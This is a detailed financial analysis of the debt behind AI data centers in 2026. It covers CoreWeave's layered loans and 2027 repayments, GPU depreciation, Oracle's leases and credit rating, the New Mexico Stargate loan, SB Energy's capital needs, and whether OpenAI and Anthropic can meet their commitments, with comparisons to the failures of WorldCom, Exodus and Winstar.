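CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, roughly 50% more than WorldCom had borrowed when it went bankrupt. CoreWeave is a *neocloud*, one of the newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity and usually borrow heavily to build it. It buys *GPUs* (graphics processing units, the main type of chip used to train and run AI models) from Nvidia, installs them in data centers and rents them to companies such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The business resembles Exodus's, but its equipment is far more expensive and it has a few large customers instead of thousands of small ones. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026).

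The figures below come from *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026), and *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025).

| $ million | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,365 | 3,661 |
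| Operating income | 52 | 207 |
| Net interest | 310 | 846 |
| Net loss | 110 | 709 |
| Backlog of contracted future revenue | 55,600 | 132,500 |

Operating income covered about a quarter of the interest in 2026. Coverage looks much better before depreciation. CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out some costs, was $838 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 61% of revenue. At the same margin, it would have been about $2.2 billion a year later, enough to cover the interest about 2.7 times. Exodus's coverage never got far above 0.25. Most of the difference between the two measures is depreciation, so whether CoreWeave can afford its debt depends largely on how fast its chips lose value.

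### Two layers of debt

CoreWeave's first layer of debt consists mainly of *delayed-draw term loans*. The lender commits the money in advance, and the borrower draws it in stages as it buys equipment. Most of these loans sit in special-purpose vehicles, and each depends on particular customer contracts:

1. A customer signs a contract for computing capacity.
2. A subsidiary borrows part of the cost of the GPUs, and the parent company finds the rest.
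3. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account, and the lender takes its interest and principal first.
4. The parent receives what is left.

The second layer of claims consists of the parent's own bonds, supplier bills and overhead. Most of the balances below come from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the company's seven loan agreements. The bond figure is total debt minus the other items.

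| Debt on September 30, 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Three oldest delayed-draw loans | 6.4 |
| Four newer delayed-draw loans | 11.2 |
| Vendor financing | 6.9 |
| Bank credit line | 1.2 |
| Bonds, convertible bonds and other debt | about 21 |
| Total | 46.9 |

Vendor financing was about 15% of the total, close to the share of Winstar's liabilities that it owed to Lucent.

The parent guarantees most of the subsidiaries' loans, so the two layers are not fully separate. Suppose a subsidiary owes $700 million but its contract and chips bring in only $500 million. With a guarantee, the lender can claim the missing $200 million from the parent, competing with the parent's bondholders. But the bondholders get nothing from the subsidiary's chips until the lender is repaid in full.

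In *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reads the loan agreements as showing that the parent guarantees every loan except delayed-draw term loan (DDTL) 4.0 and the part of DDTL 3.0 owed by one of that loan's two borrowers. The reported balances fit that reading. CoreWeave had $5.27 billion of *non-recourse* debt, which lenders cannot collect from the parent. DDTL 4.0 accounted for $4.58 billion of this, and the remaining $0.69 billion could plausibly be the unguaranteed part of DDTL 3.0. The parent was therefore responsible for about 89% of the group's debt.

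The loans also differ in how quickly CoreWeave must repay them. Each payment on DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 must be the larger of two amounts: the amount that keeps the cash expected from the contracts at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, or the amount that keeps the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost. The four newer loans follow monthly schedules fixed at signing. CoreWeave left the percentages out of the public copies of the loan agreements, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much it must repay each month.

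Under a clause in DDTL 2.1, if CoreWeave agrees to change certain customer contracts, the loan's repayments cannot fall below the amounts set at signing unless the lenders consent. This could matter when a data center opens late, because a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the service (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). In 2025 a developer fell behind on one data center, and the customer agreed to a later delivery date without reducing the contract's total value. Under a clause like the one in DDTL 2.1, such an agreement would not postpone the loan payments.

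The delayed-draw loans finance between 60% and 90% of the cost of equipment, and the parent company covers the rest. If CoreWeave could borrow 90% of the roughly $38 billion it expects to spend in 2026, the parent would need to provide $3.8 billion. If it could borrow 70%, the parent would need to provide $11.4 billion.

### The payments due in 2027

At the end of September, CoreWeave had $10.97 billion of principal due in 2027, up from $6.18 billion three months earlier. It also expected interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the last quarter of 2026. If interest stayed at about $1.1 billion a quarter, the 2027 payments would compare with its revenue as follows:

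| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Principal due in 2027 | 10.97 |
| Interest at $1.1 billion a quarter | 4.4 |
| Total debt payments | 15.4 |
| Expected revenue for 2026 | 13.0 to 13.3 |
| Expected annual rate of revenue at the end of 2026 | 20 to 21 |
| EBITDA at that rate, with a 61% margin | about 12.6 |

The payments exceed all of CoreWeave's expected 2026 revenue, though this comparison overstates the shortfall because revenue is growing quickly. At the revenue rate expected by the end of 2026, the debt service coverage ratio would be about 0.8. CoreWeave would need about $25 billion of revenue in 2027 to reach a ratio of 1.

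That looks achievable if CoreWeave delivers on time. The company expects to have more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026 and has contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts. At the same revenue per gigawatt, an average of about 2.3 gigawatts during 2027 would be enough. But the estimate leaves out interest on any further borrowing, and the 61% margin may be too high, since CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin was lower in 2026 than a year earlier.

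In November CoreWeave also expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months, compared with $3.5 billion in the first nine months of the year. Adding $9 billion to the $12.6 billion of EBITDA would raise the ratio to about 1.4. But this would count some of the money twice, because a customer that has paid in advance pays less later, when CoreWeave records the revenue. Global Crossing had the same problem with the lump sums it collected for capacity. CoreWeave also needs the prepayments to buy equipment.

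Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, is outside the delayed-draw loans and so falls on the parent. The subsidiaries should be able to pay the rest from their contracts, which is how they reduced the three oldest loans by $1.06 billion in the third quarter.

Capital spending is much larger than any of these sums. CoreWeave had $5.5 billion of cash in mid-2026 and had spent $16.1 billion on capital projects in the first half, according to longyield (2026), an investment newsletter. Its full-year budget of $37 billion to $39 billion left about $11 billion to spend in each of the remaining two quarters. At that rate, the cash would have lasted less than seven weeks without new money.

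If CoreWeave had stopped building, its estimated third-quarter EBITDA of $2.2 billion would have slightly exceeded the quarter's interest and the repayments on its oldest loans. But it has to keep building to earn most of its backlog, and without that growth it would fall short of its 2027 payments.

### Five-year loans on three-year contracts

CoreWeave has to pay for some data centers long after its customers' contracts end. In its first-quarter accounts, CoreWeave (2026) described a lease for data center infrastructure that began in 2025 and has an initial term of 14 years. That lease is small, but Gerut reported in November 2025 that the company had also signed leases that had not yet begun, with future payments of $34 billion.

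Until August 2026, the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's delayed-draw loans lasted at least as long as the loans. Then CoreWeave (2026) closed DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, backed by contracts that average about three. For roughly the last 24 months of the loan, repayment will depend on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding new ones. The company presented this as an advantage, saying that shorter contracts often bring higher prices and appeal to a wider range of businesses.

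Suppose a subsidiary buys $1,000 million of chips with a $700 million loan and $300 million from its parent. It repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, plus 10% interest on the balance. A customer pays $450 million a year for three years, and running costs are $150 million a year. When the contract ends, the loan has two years left. The subsidiary still owes $280 million and must pay $168 million in principal and interest in the fourth year.

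| Rental price in year 4 | Rent ($ million) | Cash after running costs ($ million) | Debt service coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 450 | 300 | 1.8 |
| One-third lower | 300 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Half as much | 225 | 75 | 0.4 |

A one-third fall in the rental price halves the cash available, because the running costs stay the same. The subsidiary can make its debt payment only if the price falls by no more than 29%. The lender is still fairly safe, since it has already recovered 60% of its principal. The parent is in a weaker position. Over the three years it will have received $312 million after debt payments, barely more than it put in, so nearly all its profit depends on what older chips can earn.

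CoreWeave's contracts still protect its lenders better than Exodus's did. Exodus's customers signed for as little as a year and were often start-ups. Among CoreWeave's customers, Microsoft and Meta have large, profitable businesses, though OpenAI still depends on outside investors.

### How long a GPU keeps its value

A data center building can be useful for decades, but a GPU competes with faster chips within a few years. CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years. Using four years instead would add about $208 million to quarterly depreciation for every $10 billion of equipment in use, which is as much as CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent more than $10 billion in the first half of that year. A shorter life would not change the cash it had spent, but CoreWeave would have less time to earn it back.

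The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that technology companies were overstating their profits by depreciating AI chips too slowly, given that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. A company short of power may also earn more by replacing a chip that still works with a newer one that does several times as much with the same electricity.

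In August 2026, however, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that Nvidia's newest chips were renting at record prices and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune (2026) reported. This is good evidence that old chips can remain useful when computing capacity is scarce, although CoreWeave has a strong interest in that conclusion. His statement also implies that rents for the older chips had fallen before they recovered, and they could fall again once supply catches up with demand.

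Lenders' behavior is less self-interested evidence. Investors wanted to buy more of DDTL 5.5 than was available, although they knew they would be relying on renewals. They charged for that risk through an interest rate 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark short-term rate, and the loan is rated below investment grade. DDTL 4.0, an investment-grade loan of up to $8.5 billion, pays only 2.25 points above SOFR on its floating-rate part, according to CoreWeave. It is reportedly secured partly by contracts with Meta, so the 3.25-point gap between the two loans reflects the strength of the customers as well as doubts about old chips.

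Rental prices are only indirect evidence of what a lender could get by selling the chips. A lender would most likely have to sell when customers had stopped renewing, and other neoclouds might then be selling the same chips. Telecom lenders faced the same fire-sale problem, but a buyer can move GPUs to another building, unlike buried fiber, and the largest cloud companies might have the cash to buy them. However, the owner of a five-year-old GPU probably cannot wait for demand to recover, as a patient owner could with fiber that was still usable ten years later.

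### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia has taken on part of the risk that CoreWeave's customers will not renew. In September 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion and runs until 2032. Nvidia is also CoreWeave's main chip supplier and a shareholder. It invested another $2 billion in January 2026, at $87.20 a share.

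The $6.3 billion is small compared with CoreWeave's debts. It equals about five months of the payments due in 2027 and less than 5% of the backlog. Spread evenly to 2032, it comes to less than $1 billion a year, which would not cover one quarter's interest.

Still, CoreWeave would need the money only for capacity it could not sell. At the revenue per gigawatt it expects at the end of 2026, $6.3 billion would pay for about a third of its active capacity for a year. That could cover a gap between large customers. It would be much less useful in a long slump, when rents were low everywhere and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. It also would not cover capacity that CoreWeave fails to deliver on time.

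### The sell-off of October 2026

In 2026, CoreWeave relied heavily on unsecured debt issued by the parent company. Its total debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months, and $14.5 billion of that came from bonds and convertible bonds. CoreWeave raised more than $10 billion by selling these bonds in the second quarter.

In October investors demanded much higher yields on this debt. Bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by the middle of the month, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The company's shares fell about 15.5% on October 14. The next day, the yield on its October 2031 bond briefly passed 16%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). The shares lost more than 40% over the month, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave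 übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

Nobody identified a single cause. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, pointed to several days of falling prices for AI shares and to an unexpectedly high inflation figure on October 14, which briefly drove the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3%. John Atkins of the data company PitchBook told them that investors disliked speculative debt that borrowers would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates". Intrator wrote to staff that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

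The 16% yield meant that investors would pay less for the bonds CoreWeave had already sold, though the interest CoreWeave owed on them stayed the same. A five-year bond with a 9.675% interest rate is worth about 79 cents on the dollar when buyers demand 16%. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the loss on Winstar's bonds, which were trading at 40 cents on the dollar a month before its bankruptcy. New borrowing would cost more immediately, with another $630 million a year in interest for every $10 billion raised at 16% instead of 9.675%.

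High yields do not always lead to default. Amazon recovered after its bonds yielded 13%, but it had no large repayment due for years, whereas CoreWeave had nearly $11 billion to repay in 2027. Like Amazon, CoreWeave did raise some of its money in time. In the quarter before the sell-off, it sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes due in 2033.

### Management's reply

When CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on November 10, Intrator said the company would not use the unsecured debt market at current yields and added, "Nor do we need to." Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027. He expected the parent to take on less than $5 billion of new debt over that time, according to Dina. This is consistent with his first statement if the new debt is secured or if yields fall.

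The company planned to rely on four other sources:

- delayed-draw loans, which it said could finance 70% to 100% of the related capital spending
- customer prepayments, which it had obtained on 70% of its deals in 2026
- vendor financing
- cash from its own operations

The plan is plausible, but it replaces the source that provided more than half of CoreWeave's new debt in 2026. It also makes the company more dependent on its customers, whose contracts support the loans and who supply the prepayments. If customers signed fewer contracts, CoreWeave would lose access to both loans and prepayments at once, although it would also have less to build.

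Early talks on CoreWeave's next delayed-draw loan suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its bonds. Investors evidently saw less risk in a claim on a strong customer's payments than in a claim on whatever the parent company had left. The cheaper loans do not make the bondholders safer, because they give other lenders first claim on more of the contracts.

### The December financing

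On December 7 CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new funding. It said this was enough to cover what it needed to deliver its existing contracts through 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*. The money came from four sources:

| Source | $ billion | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| New delayed-draw loan, DDTL 4.5 | 4.35 | Repayment by a subsidiary, mainly from a contract with Meta |
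| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3.0 | New shares, and warrants to buy more |
| Other investors | about 0.65 | New shares |
| A new customer | over 1.5 | Computing services in the future |

CoreWeave, the parent company, does not guarantee DDTL 4.5, and Fitch expected to rate the loan A−, well within investment grade. The interest rate is 3 percentage points above SOFR, up from 2.25 on DDTL 4.0 in March. The cost of borrowing against Meta's contracts had therefore risen, but only by a fraction of the increase in CoreWeave's bond yields.

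Jane Street is also a CoreWeave customer, with a $6 billion contract signed in April. It agreed to pay $60 for each share, 25% more than the last closing price of about $48. But each share came with a *warrant*, the right to buy another share for $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors valued the warrants at about $18 to $32 each. By that estimate, Jane Street paid $28 to $42 for the share itself, a discount to the last closing price.

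Because its share price had fallen, CoreWeave had to issue more shares to raise the money. In April Jane Street paid $109 a share for a $1 billion stake. At that price, CoreWeave could have raised $3 billion with about 28 million shares. In December it had to issue 50 million, counting 43 million that Jane Street can take up later for almost nothing. This added about 9% to the number of shares, and the $95 warrants could eventually add as much again. eToys had the same problem in a much worse form.

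CoreWeave's shares fell another 5.65% on the day of the announcement, to about 75% below their June 2025 peak, according to the Chinese financial news report *前一笔投资已亏56%，华尔街量化巨头为何再砸30亿美元押注CoreWeave？* (金融界, 2026). Existing shareholders had reason to dislike the terms, but the deal was better for bondholders because it added no debt.

The $4.35 billion loan pays for equipment for one customer, so it does little to help the parent repay its other debts. The share sales and the prepayment bring in about $5.1 billion, close to the $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of principal due in 2027 outside the delayed-draw loans. CoreWeave cannot use all of this money for repayment because it also has to pay its share of construction costs. The new money makes a cash shortage in 2027 less likely if CoreWeave finishes its data centers on time and collects the other prepayments it expects. Any new contracts will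 need further funding.

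## Oracle, OpenAI and data centers built for one customer

CoreWeave has profitable customers such as Microsoft and Meta, but the expansion of Oracle, an older and much larger software company, depends mainly on OpenAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still spends far more cash than it takes in. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $125 billion of debt. It had also committed to $288 billion in rent on leases that had not yet begun, nearly all of them for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*.

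### Who pays whom

Most of the sites belong to Stargate, a $500 billion building program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank lead. A typical site works like this:

1. A developer sets up a company to own the site. Investors put in part of the cost and banks lend the rest.
2. Oracle signs a long lease, and the banks count on its rent for repayment.
3. Oracle fills the building with chips.
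4. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing.

Each company normally has a contract only with its neighbor in the chain, so the banks have no direct claim on OpenAI. Who loses money first depends on what goes wrong:

| Event | OpenAI's payment to Oracle | Oracle's rent to the developer | The developer's payment to its banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays late | Overdue | Still due | Still due, and the rent covers it |
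| OpenAI negotiates a smaller contract | Falls | Still due on signed leases | Still due, and the rent covers it |
| The building opens late | Not yet due | Oracle may be able to delay it | Still due, with no rent coming in |
| Oracle defaults | Due only if Oracle keeps providing the service | Overdue | Still due, and the developer needs a new tenant |

Oracle therefore takes most of the risk that OpenAI cannot pay, while the developer and its banks take much of the risk of delay.

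Reports put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' own statements and did not find that figure. It did find a June 2025 filing about a contract with an unnamed customer that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. It also quotes Oracle's warning that its lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". CoreWeave has the same mismatch between leases and customer contracts, on a smaller scale.

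### Oracle's cash and debt

These figures come from Oracle (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors. Free cash flow here is cash from operations minus capital spending.

| $ billion | Year to May 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| Cash from operations | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Part of that from long-term customer prepayments | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Capital spending | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | −5.4 |
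| Free cash flow without the prepayments | −28.3 | −16.8 |
| Interest | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Debt at the end of the period | 129.5 | 125.3 |
| Cash and securities at the end of the period | 31.9 | 37.1 |

Oracle can easily pay its interest. Its EBITDA for the August quarter was about $10.1 billion, or seven times the interest. Construction strains its finances because, excluding the prepayments, cash from operations covered only 41% of capital spending that quarter. The prepayments arrive so far ahead of the service that accounting rules treat them partly as loans, on which Oracle records interest.

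The largest cloud companies, or *hyperscalers*, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, have paid for most of their data centers with their own cash. When they borrow, they can usually stop building and repay the debt from their other businesses. Oracle also has such a business, software support, for which customers pay about $19.8 billion a year. But that revenue has barely changed in three years, and Oracle's planned capital spending for fiscal 2027 is more than four times as large. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, calls Oracle the weakest of the hyperscalers and notes that it has the lowest credit rating.

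Oracle expects to spend roughly $70 billion of its own money on capital projects in fiscal 2027, after counting prepayments, and spent $18 billion of that in the first quarter. If its operating cash stays 44% above the previous year's level, as it did in that quarter without the prepayments, the rest of the year looks like this:

| September 2026 to May 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital spending, after customer prepayments | 52 |
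| Dividends | 5 |
| Debt due within a year | 8 |
| Cash from operations, without prepayments | −28 |
| Cash needed | 37 |
| Cash and securities at the end of August | 37 |

On these assumptions, Oracle's runway ends at about the same time as its fiscal year, although some of the $8 billion falls due later. Oracle has other sources of money, including a $10 billion bank credit line that it had not used at the end of May. In June, Oracle said it would raise about $40 billion during the fiscal year, half of it from shares, and would issue no more debt in calendar 2026. It had sold the $20 billion of shares by the end of August, leaving about $20 billion to raise.

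Most of Oracle's debt isn't due for years, which is a strength. Of the $130.1 billion of principal it owed in May, $90.3 billion is due after fiscal 2031, so it must repay an average of $8 billion a year until then. But new borrowing has become more expensive. Oracle paid 6.10% on 40-year bonds in September 2025 and 6.85% five months later.

### The rating and the cost of insurance

On July 9, 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. S&P estimated that Oracle's yearly cash deficit could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the main index of US corporate debt, more than any other nonfinancial company except Amazon.

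S&P gave the rating a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect another change soon. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that S&P was too generous. S&P said Oracle's finances were not at an investment-grade level, but it gave the company time because it expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. It could cut the rating if Oracle's debt rises relative to EBITDA, or if free cash flow is not positive in 2028. S&P had already raised its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion.

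Koharki also points out that S&P expects Oracle's debt to grow by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest by only 271%. He concludes that the forecast assumes much lower interest rates, which would be odd for a company whose credit is getting worse. He may be right, but the gap could also arise if Oracle borrows much of the money late in the period, before it owes a full year's interest. His broader point is stronger, because the rating depends on cash that Oracle has yet to earn.

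A downgrade to junk would make it harder for Oracle to raise the next $20 billion, and high-yield investors would have far more debt to absorb than they did with WorldCom. It would not make Oracle's existing bonds fall due, just as WorldCom's downgrade did not trigger repayment of its bonds.

On October 19 a dealer quoted 2.95% a year for a five-year credit default swap on Oracle, so insuring $10 million of its debt would cost $295,000 a year. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 4.9% a year, or 22% over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance want a profit for bearing it. CoreWeave's bond prices in the same month implied a default risk of more than 60%, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

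### If OpenAI stopped paying

No customer supplied 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so Oracle could lose OpenAI's current payments without much trouble. The greater danger is the rent on buildings it has leased to serve OpenAI in the future. The following worst-case estimate assumes that OpenAI supplies 10% of current revenue and stops paying, that every lease that has not yet begun is for OpenAI, that these leases last 15 years on average, and that Oracle finds no other customer.

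| | $ billion per year |
|---|---|
| EBITDA at the August quarter's rate | 40 |
| Lost revenue from OpenAI | −8 |
| Rent on leases that have not yet begun | −19 |
| EBITDA left | 13 |
| Interest | 5.7 |

Interest coverage would fall from 7 to about 2.3. Oracle could still pay the interest on its debt, but it would have little left for taxes, dividends and principal repayments, and it would almost certainly lose its investment-grade rating. The estimate leaves out the cost of chips that Oracle has already ordered. OpenAI's share of revenue has also probably risen since May, so Oracle's position could be worse than estimated. But the rent would build up gradually as the buildings opened, and Oracle could probably rent some of the space to others.

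### The New Mexico project

Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how delay affects a developer's lenders. In late 2025, about 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for construction, relying on Oracle's promise to lease the site. The investment firm Blue Owl put in several billion dollars of equity, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. The banks planned to sell much of the debt to other investors, as is common with large loans.

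Local opposition slowed the project. In the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans, and a gas pipeline to supply the site's power fell behind schedule. On September 10 Oracle's finance chief said there was no sign the site would miss the company's timetable, though Oracle was still applying for air permits, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

Eight days later, banks including Santander and Jefferies were quoting the $18 billion loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, or $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. The sale to other investors had stalled, leaving the banks with more of the debt than they had planned to keep, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*.

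On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a clause that excuses a company from its duties when events outside its control intervene. Peck explains that the notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but did not cancel the lease, and that Oracle still described the project as on schedule. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets took the notice as a sign that Oracle now saw more risk.

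What a price of 90 cents implies depends on how much the banks would recover after a default. If the whole discount reflects expected losses, then

probability of default = 10 ÷ (100 − recovery in cents)

| Recovery after default, cents per dollar | Implied probability of default |
|---|---|
| 75 | 40% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 25 | 13% |

However, the discount may have little to do with default. If the loan has four years left and buyers now want about 3 percentage points more interest than it pays, it is worth about 90 cents on the dollar even if everyone expects full repayment. The interest rates on CoreWeave's investment-grade loan and its riskier one differ by about the same amount. Investors therefore seem to have stopped treating the discounted loan as investment grade, though they were far from expecting a collapse. By comparison, Winstar's bank loans traded in the low 70s a month before its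 bankruptcy.

Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were cheaper than the loan, at 77 cents on the dollar, but the lower price does not make them riskier, because long bonds lose more value when interest rates rise. The bonds pay 5.95% interest and yield about 8% at that price, which is expensive borrowing for Oracle but well below CoreWeave's 16%.

If the developer had drawn the whole loan at 7% interest, each month of delay in collecting rent would add about $105 million to its costs. A bank could probably recover a good deal from a finished building with power and a tenant, but a half-built site without an air permit is much harder to sell.

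Some of the trouble is specific to this site. In April the bond manager Pimco put $10 billion into debt for another Oracle data center, so large investors were willing to finance Oracle as a tenant. But by late October Pimco had sold about half of that holding at a profit, Schmedders reports. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November an unnamed seller put up for sale $500 million of loans that had been made to a dozen data centers, including some of the debt from the site where Oracle had issued its notice.

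The banks can absorb a loss of this size. Their average share of the loan is $900 million, so a 10% discount would mean an average loss of $90 million per bank. The stalled sale matters more for future projects, because a bank that cannot sell its old data center loans has less room to make new ones.

### SB Energy

SB Energy, a data center developer, is in a much weaker position than Oracle. SoftBank owns most of it, and OpenAI and Nvidia have also backed it. According to a Financial Times report that Parekh summarizes, it has not completed any data centers and needs $174 billion of capital to deliver $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. Unlike Oracle, SB Energy has no large software business to cover the gap if OpenAI pays late.

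SB Energy's main project is in Pike County, Ohio, where the first phase would have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and open in stages between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI is to lease the finished buildings for 20 years. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $139 million and a net loss of $3.2 billion, according to *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026).

In September, SB Energy filed to go public, reportedly hoping to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia agreed to buy another $3 billion of shares, half when the company listed and half later. Even if SB Energy raised $10 billion, that would be less than 6% of the capital it needs. If it borrowed the other $164 billion at 7%, it would owe about $11.5 billion a year in interest, around 40 times its current yearly revenue.

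By October the share sale was on hold. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that SB Energy might wait until 2027. Lenders had also become more cautious, and worldwide borrowing for AI projects fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. SB Energy's needs would equal more than seven months of that borrowing at September's pace.

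To reassure lenders, Nvidia has offered to guarantee up to $105 billion of the Ohio project's *residual value*. Nvidia would pay if the assets were later worth less than an agreed amount. Like its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, the guarantee would be least reliable in a long slump.

SB Energy has an advantage over a telecom company of 2000 because it has a tenant before it builds. It has also built so little that it can still drop some projects before it borrows for them. But a delay could leave it with interest to pay and no rent, as in New Mexico, and it has no other substantial income.

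### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to an internal presentation from July that the Financial Times obtained. It also expected to use $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. So even if OpenAI meets its forecast, it will depend on investors and lenders for years.

The forecast requires revenue to grow by about 77% a year. The table shows how much depends on that rate, assuming steady growth and no change in spending.

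| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in 2030 ($ billion) | Total revenue, 2026 to 2030 ($ billion) | Cash used, 2026 to 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (forecast) | 350 | 760 | 278 |
| 50% | 182 | 475 | 563 |

If OpenAI grew 50% a year, which would be remarkable for a company of its size, it would still need twice as much outside money. It would more likely cut its spending than raise that much, and much of that spending is revenue that Oracle and SB Energy are counting on. Its reported contract with Oracle and its share of SB Energy's contracts, which is more than half, total over $500 billion, not including its agreements with CoreWeave and others.

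Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is closer to covering its costs. In November, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that it had an operating loss of $567 million. But Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

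If Anthropic had to pay the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would need about $90 billion a year, compared with current revenue of $68 billion a year. If revenue grew another 47% next quarter, as it did in the latest one, it would reach $100 billion a year, which would cover the yearly commitments but leave little for staff and other costs. Growth was slowing quickly, though from a very high rate of 144% the quarter before.

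### Which commitments are firm

The largest figures combine debts that a company must pay with promises that it may be able to change:

| Commitment | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Interest and principal on Oracle's bonds | Due whatever happens to its customers |
| Oracle's $288 billion of future leases | Binding, but Oracle may be able to delay rent if a building is late |
| Oracle's planned capital spending | Partly adjustable; harder to cut once it has ordered the chips |
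| Anthropic's $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale | Anthropic can leave if a major site in West Virginia falls behind |
| Stargate's $500 billion total | A plan, which the partners can scale back where they have not signed contracts |

A right to leave protects Anthropic but increases the risk to Nscale's lenders. Similarly, the force majeure notice can be good news for Oracle's bondholders but not for the banks in New Mexico. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company would not want to make lease payments on a project that does not yet exist.

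A binding contract is worth only what the customer can pay, as Exodus found with its dot-com customers. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle could demand full payment and risk bankrupting its largest future customer, or accept less while still owing its own debts in full. Oracle would probably accept less, so lenders should be cautious about treating its $664 billion backlog as future cash.

### The borrowers' case

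Oracle argues that its customers want more computing than it can supply, and recent results support this. Its cloud infrastructure revenue was $7.4 billion in the August quarter, up 121% from a year earlier. It delivered 850 megawatts of capacity that quarter, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. By June it had delivered 42% of the capacity at its main site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, according to The Next Web. These data centers are working and have a paying customer, whereas much of the fiber of 2001 never carried any traffic.

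Oracle's revenue should keep rising fast if it builds its data centers on time. The company expects to turn about 13% of its backlog, or $86 billion, into revenue within 12 months. Its contracts last for years, so a brief fall in computing prices should hurt Oracle less than falling bandwidth prices hurt companies that sold at market rates.

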